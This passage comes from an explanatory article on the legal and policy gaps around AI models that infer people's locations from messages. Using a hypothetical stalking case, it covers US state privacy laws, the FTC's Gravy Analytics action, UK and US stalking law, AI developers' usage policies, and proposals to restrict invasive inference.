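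A confident but wrong address could still meet California's definition, which may require only that the company intended to use the data to locate someone. Virginia's definition requires "precision and accuracy", which an address in the wrong town would lack. If the model gave both Richmonds as possible answers, neither definition would clearly apply, although a stalker who knew Lena might need nothing more to find her.

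An inferred address that falls outside these definitions can still have some protection. California's law treats inferences as ordinary personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone. It also lists the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages as sensitive, unless the company was the intended recipient. The law might therefore protect Lena's own messages better than Daniel's messages about her.

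Under California's law, Lena's right to see, correct or delete specific information does not extend to information that a company keeps on behalf of another person. If Maya's assistant saved the address for Maya, the company could therefore refuse Lena's request. Like the other state laws, California's does not apply to private individuals or the police.

### The Gravy Analytics case

Although there is no general federal law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2024, it announced a case against Gravy Analytics, a company that collected and sold phone location data. According to Radway and colleagues, the company did this even when people had not consented, and the data came from roughly a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship.

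The FTC's complaint accused the company of selling both coordinates and sensitive inferences it had drawn from people's movements, such as their medical conditions and religious beliefs. A company that inferred a clinic visit from messages and sold that inference could face a similar charge, which would not depend on locating the person within a 1,850-foot radius.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, disagreed with that part of the case. He supported the action over missing consent, but argued that the law does not limit what a company may infer from data it has acquired lawfully. He became the FTC's chair in January 2025. Gravy Analytics also settled, so no court ruled on the question.

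In January 2025, the FTC finalized an order that largely barred Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel from selling or using sensitive location data. The order made exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it did not fully block government purchases. It also could not undo past collection, and in 2025 hackers stole terabytes of the company's location data, gathered from thousands of apps, including Tinder and several pregnancy trackers.

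### When a stalker does the searching

Data protection law may not apply to Lena's former partner, but criminal law can. In England, stalking is an offence under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997. Its examples of stalking include following someone, watching or spying on them, and monitoring their use of electronic communications. The list is not exhaustive, so it doesn't matter much that he searched Daniel's messages rather than Lena's.

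The act requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two incidents, that amounts to harassment. If he searched Daniel's phone and then waited outside the flat in Whitby, a prosecutor could present the two together. Harassment would be harder to prove if he only checked each week where she had been and she never found out.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 may fit the search itself better. It makes it an offence to knowingly access data on a computer without permission, and a phone is a computer. One search is enough, even if it didn't alarm Lena. But if the former partner used a tablet that he and Daniel shared, he might claim that he had permission. The police would also need to find out about the search.

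US federal stalking law requires at least two acts and an intent such as to harass or intimidate. It covers online conduct that causes, or would be expected to cause, substantial emotional distress, so a prosecutor may not need to prove that the victim knew about the conduct at the time. Laws on tracking devices are less useful. California's, for instance, forbids using one to follow a person but defines it as a device attached to a vehicle or other movable thing, a description that doesn't seem to fit a chatbot that infers location from messages.

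### What AI companies forbid

AI developers' usage policies forbid some location profiling by contract, regardless of local law. Developers revise these policies often, so the rules that apply depend on the date.

Anthropic's September 2025 policy is the most specific about location. It forbids using the company's products to target or track a person's physical location without their consent. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids compiling, monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. This would cover a location profile, though the policy doesn't mention location. Google's December 2024 policy forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without legally required consent.

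Radway and colleagues find gaps in policies like these. An app with a user's consent to read their contacts and calendar may satisfy Google's rule on personal data while inferring things the user never expected. The researchers know of no Google rule that specifically prohibits using its Gemini models to infer private information. Apple's rules for the model built into its devices do not explicitly prohibit this either.

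Some policies restrict what users may infer about people. Meta's terms for its Llama 3 models, for example, forbid users to "infer private or sensitive information" about people without a legal right to do so. But Meta can do little to enforce this rule, because anyone can download the models and run them where Meta cannot see how they are used.

None of these policies makes clear when questions about a friend become tracking, or how many questions it takes. Daniel's question about Lena's train would probably be acceptable, even without her consent, but a log of everywhere she has slept would not.

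Government customers may want different terms from other customers. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2026 dispute between the federal government and Anthropic that reportedly arose in part because Anthropic wanted to stop the government from using its products for mass domestic surveillance. The Defense Department wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose. Requiring only that uses be lawful gives people limited protection while the law on buying data and on inference is unsettled. If agencies may buy location records without a warrant, analysing them with a model could also be lawful.

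An agency that disagrees with one developer's terms can also turn to another developer or run an open model itself. But a developer's public refusal can draw attention to a use that Congress has not considered, as this dispute did.

### Proposals to restrict invasive inference

Radway and colleagues recommend that usage policies explicitly prohibit using models to produce "privacy invasive inferences about users." This rule would bar an app from treating someone's agreement to share their calendar as agreement to everything a model can deduce from it. It would also give a developer clear grounds for ending an advertising company's access if the company was building profiles. But the proposed wording covers only users, and it would have to include people who appear in a user's data to help Lena.

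One objection to such a ban is that developers could not enforce it. They see the text that an app sends, but often not what the app does with the answer, and a request to "summarise this person's week" could come from a diary app or a data broker. To find out, they would have to inspect more of their customers' private messages, which would itself reduce privacy. The ban would work best against companies that send millions of similar requests, because the pattern is detectable and the companies risk losing their business, and would be much less effective against a former partner who asks one question.

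The other objection is that many inferences are useful to the people involved. A relief organisation may need to work out from a family's messages where a missing relative was last seen, and a woman preparing to leave a violent partner may want to know what her own messages reveal. A rule against all location inference would forbid both uses. A rule against "invasive" inference would allow them, but developers would have to decide what is invasive, which depends on who is asking and why. A narrower rule might forbid compiling a dated record of another adult's movements without their consent, with exceptions for emergencies and legal duties. It would be easier to apply, but it would still permit single questions about a person's location, which can be enough to find them.

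The campaign group Privacy International describes a similar problem with photos in *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026). It warns that models can locate ordinary pictures even after someone has removed the GPS data, and that this could help people carry out covert surveillance or publish someone's whereabouts. It also accepts that the ability may have good uses, such as in investigative journalism and robotics. The group calls for harmonised ways to assess and reduce the risks and to govern the models, because the present rules leave gaps in accountability.

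Applied to messages, such an approach could require developers to measure how accurately a new model locates third parties before they release it. Unlike a usage policy, this requirement would also cover open models, because developers would run the test before anyone could download them. What a developer should do about a high score is less clear, because the same ability that lets a model work out that "Bean" is Lena, and that she is no longer going to Richmond on Thursday, also lets it give Daniel the right answer about the quiz.
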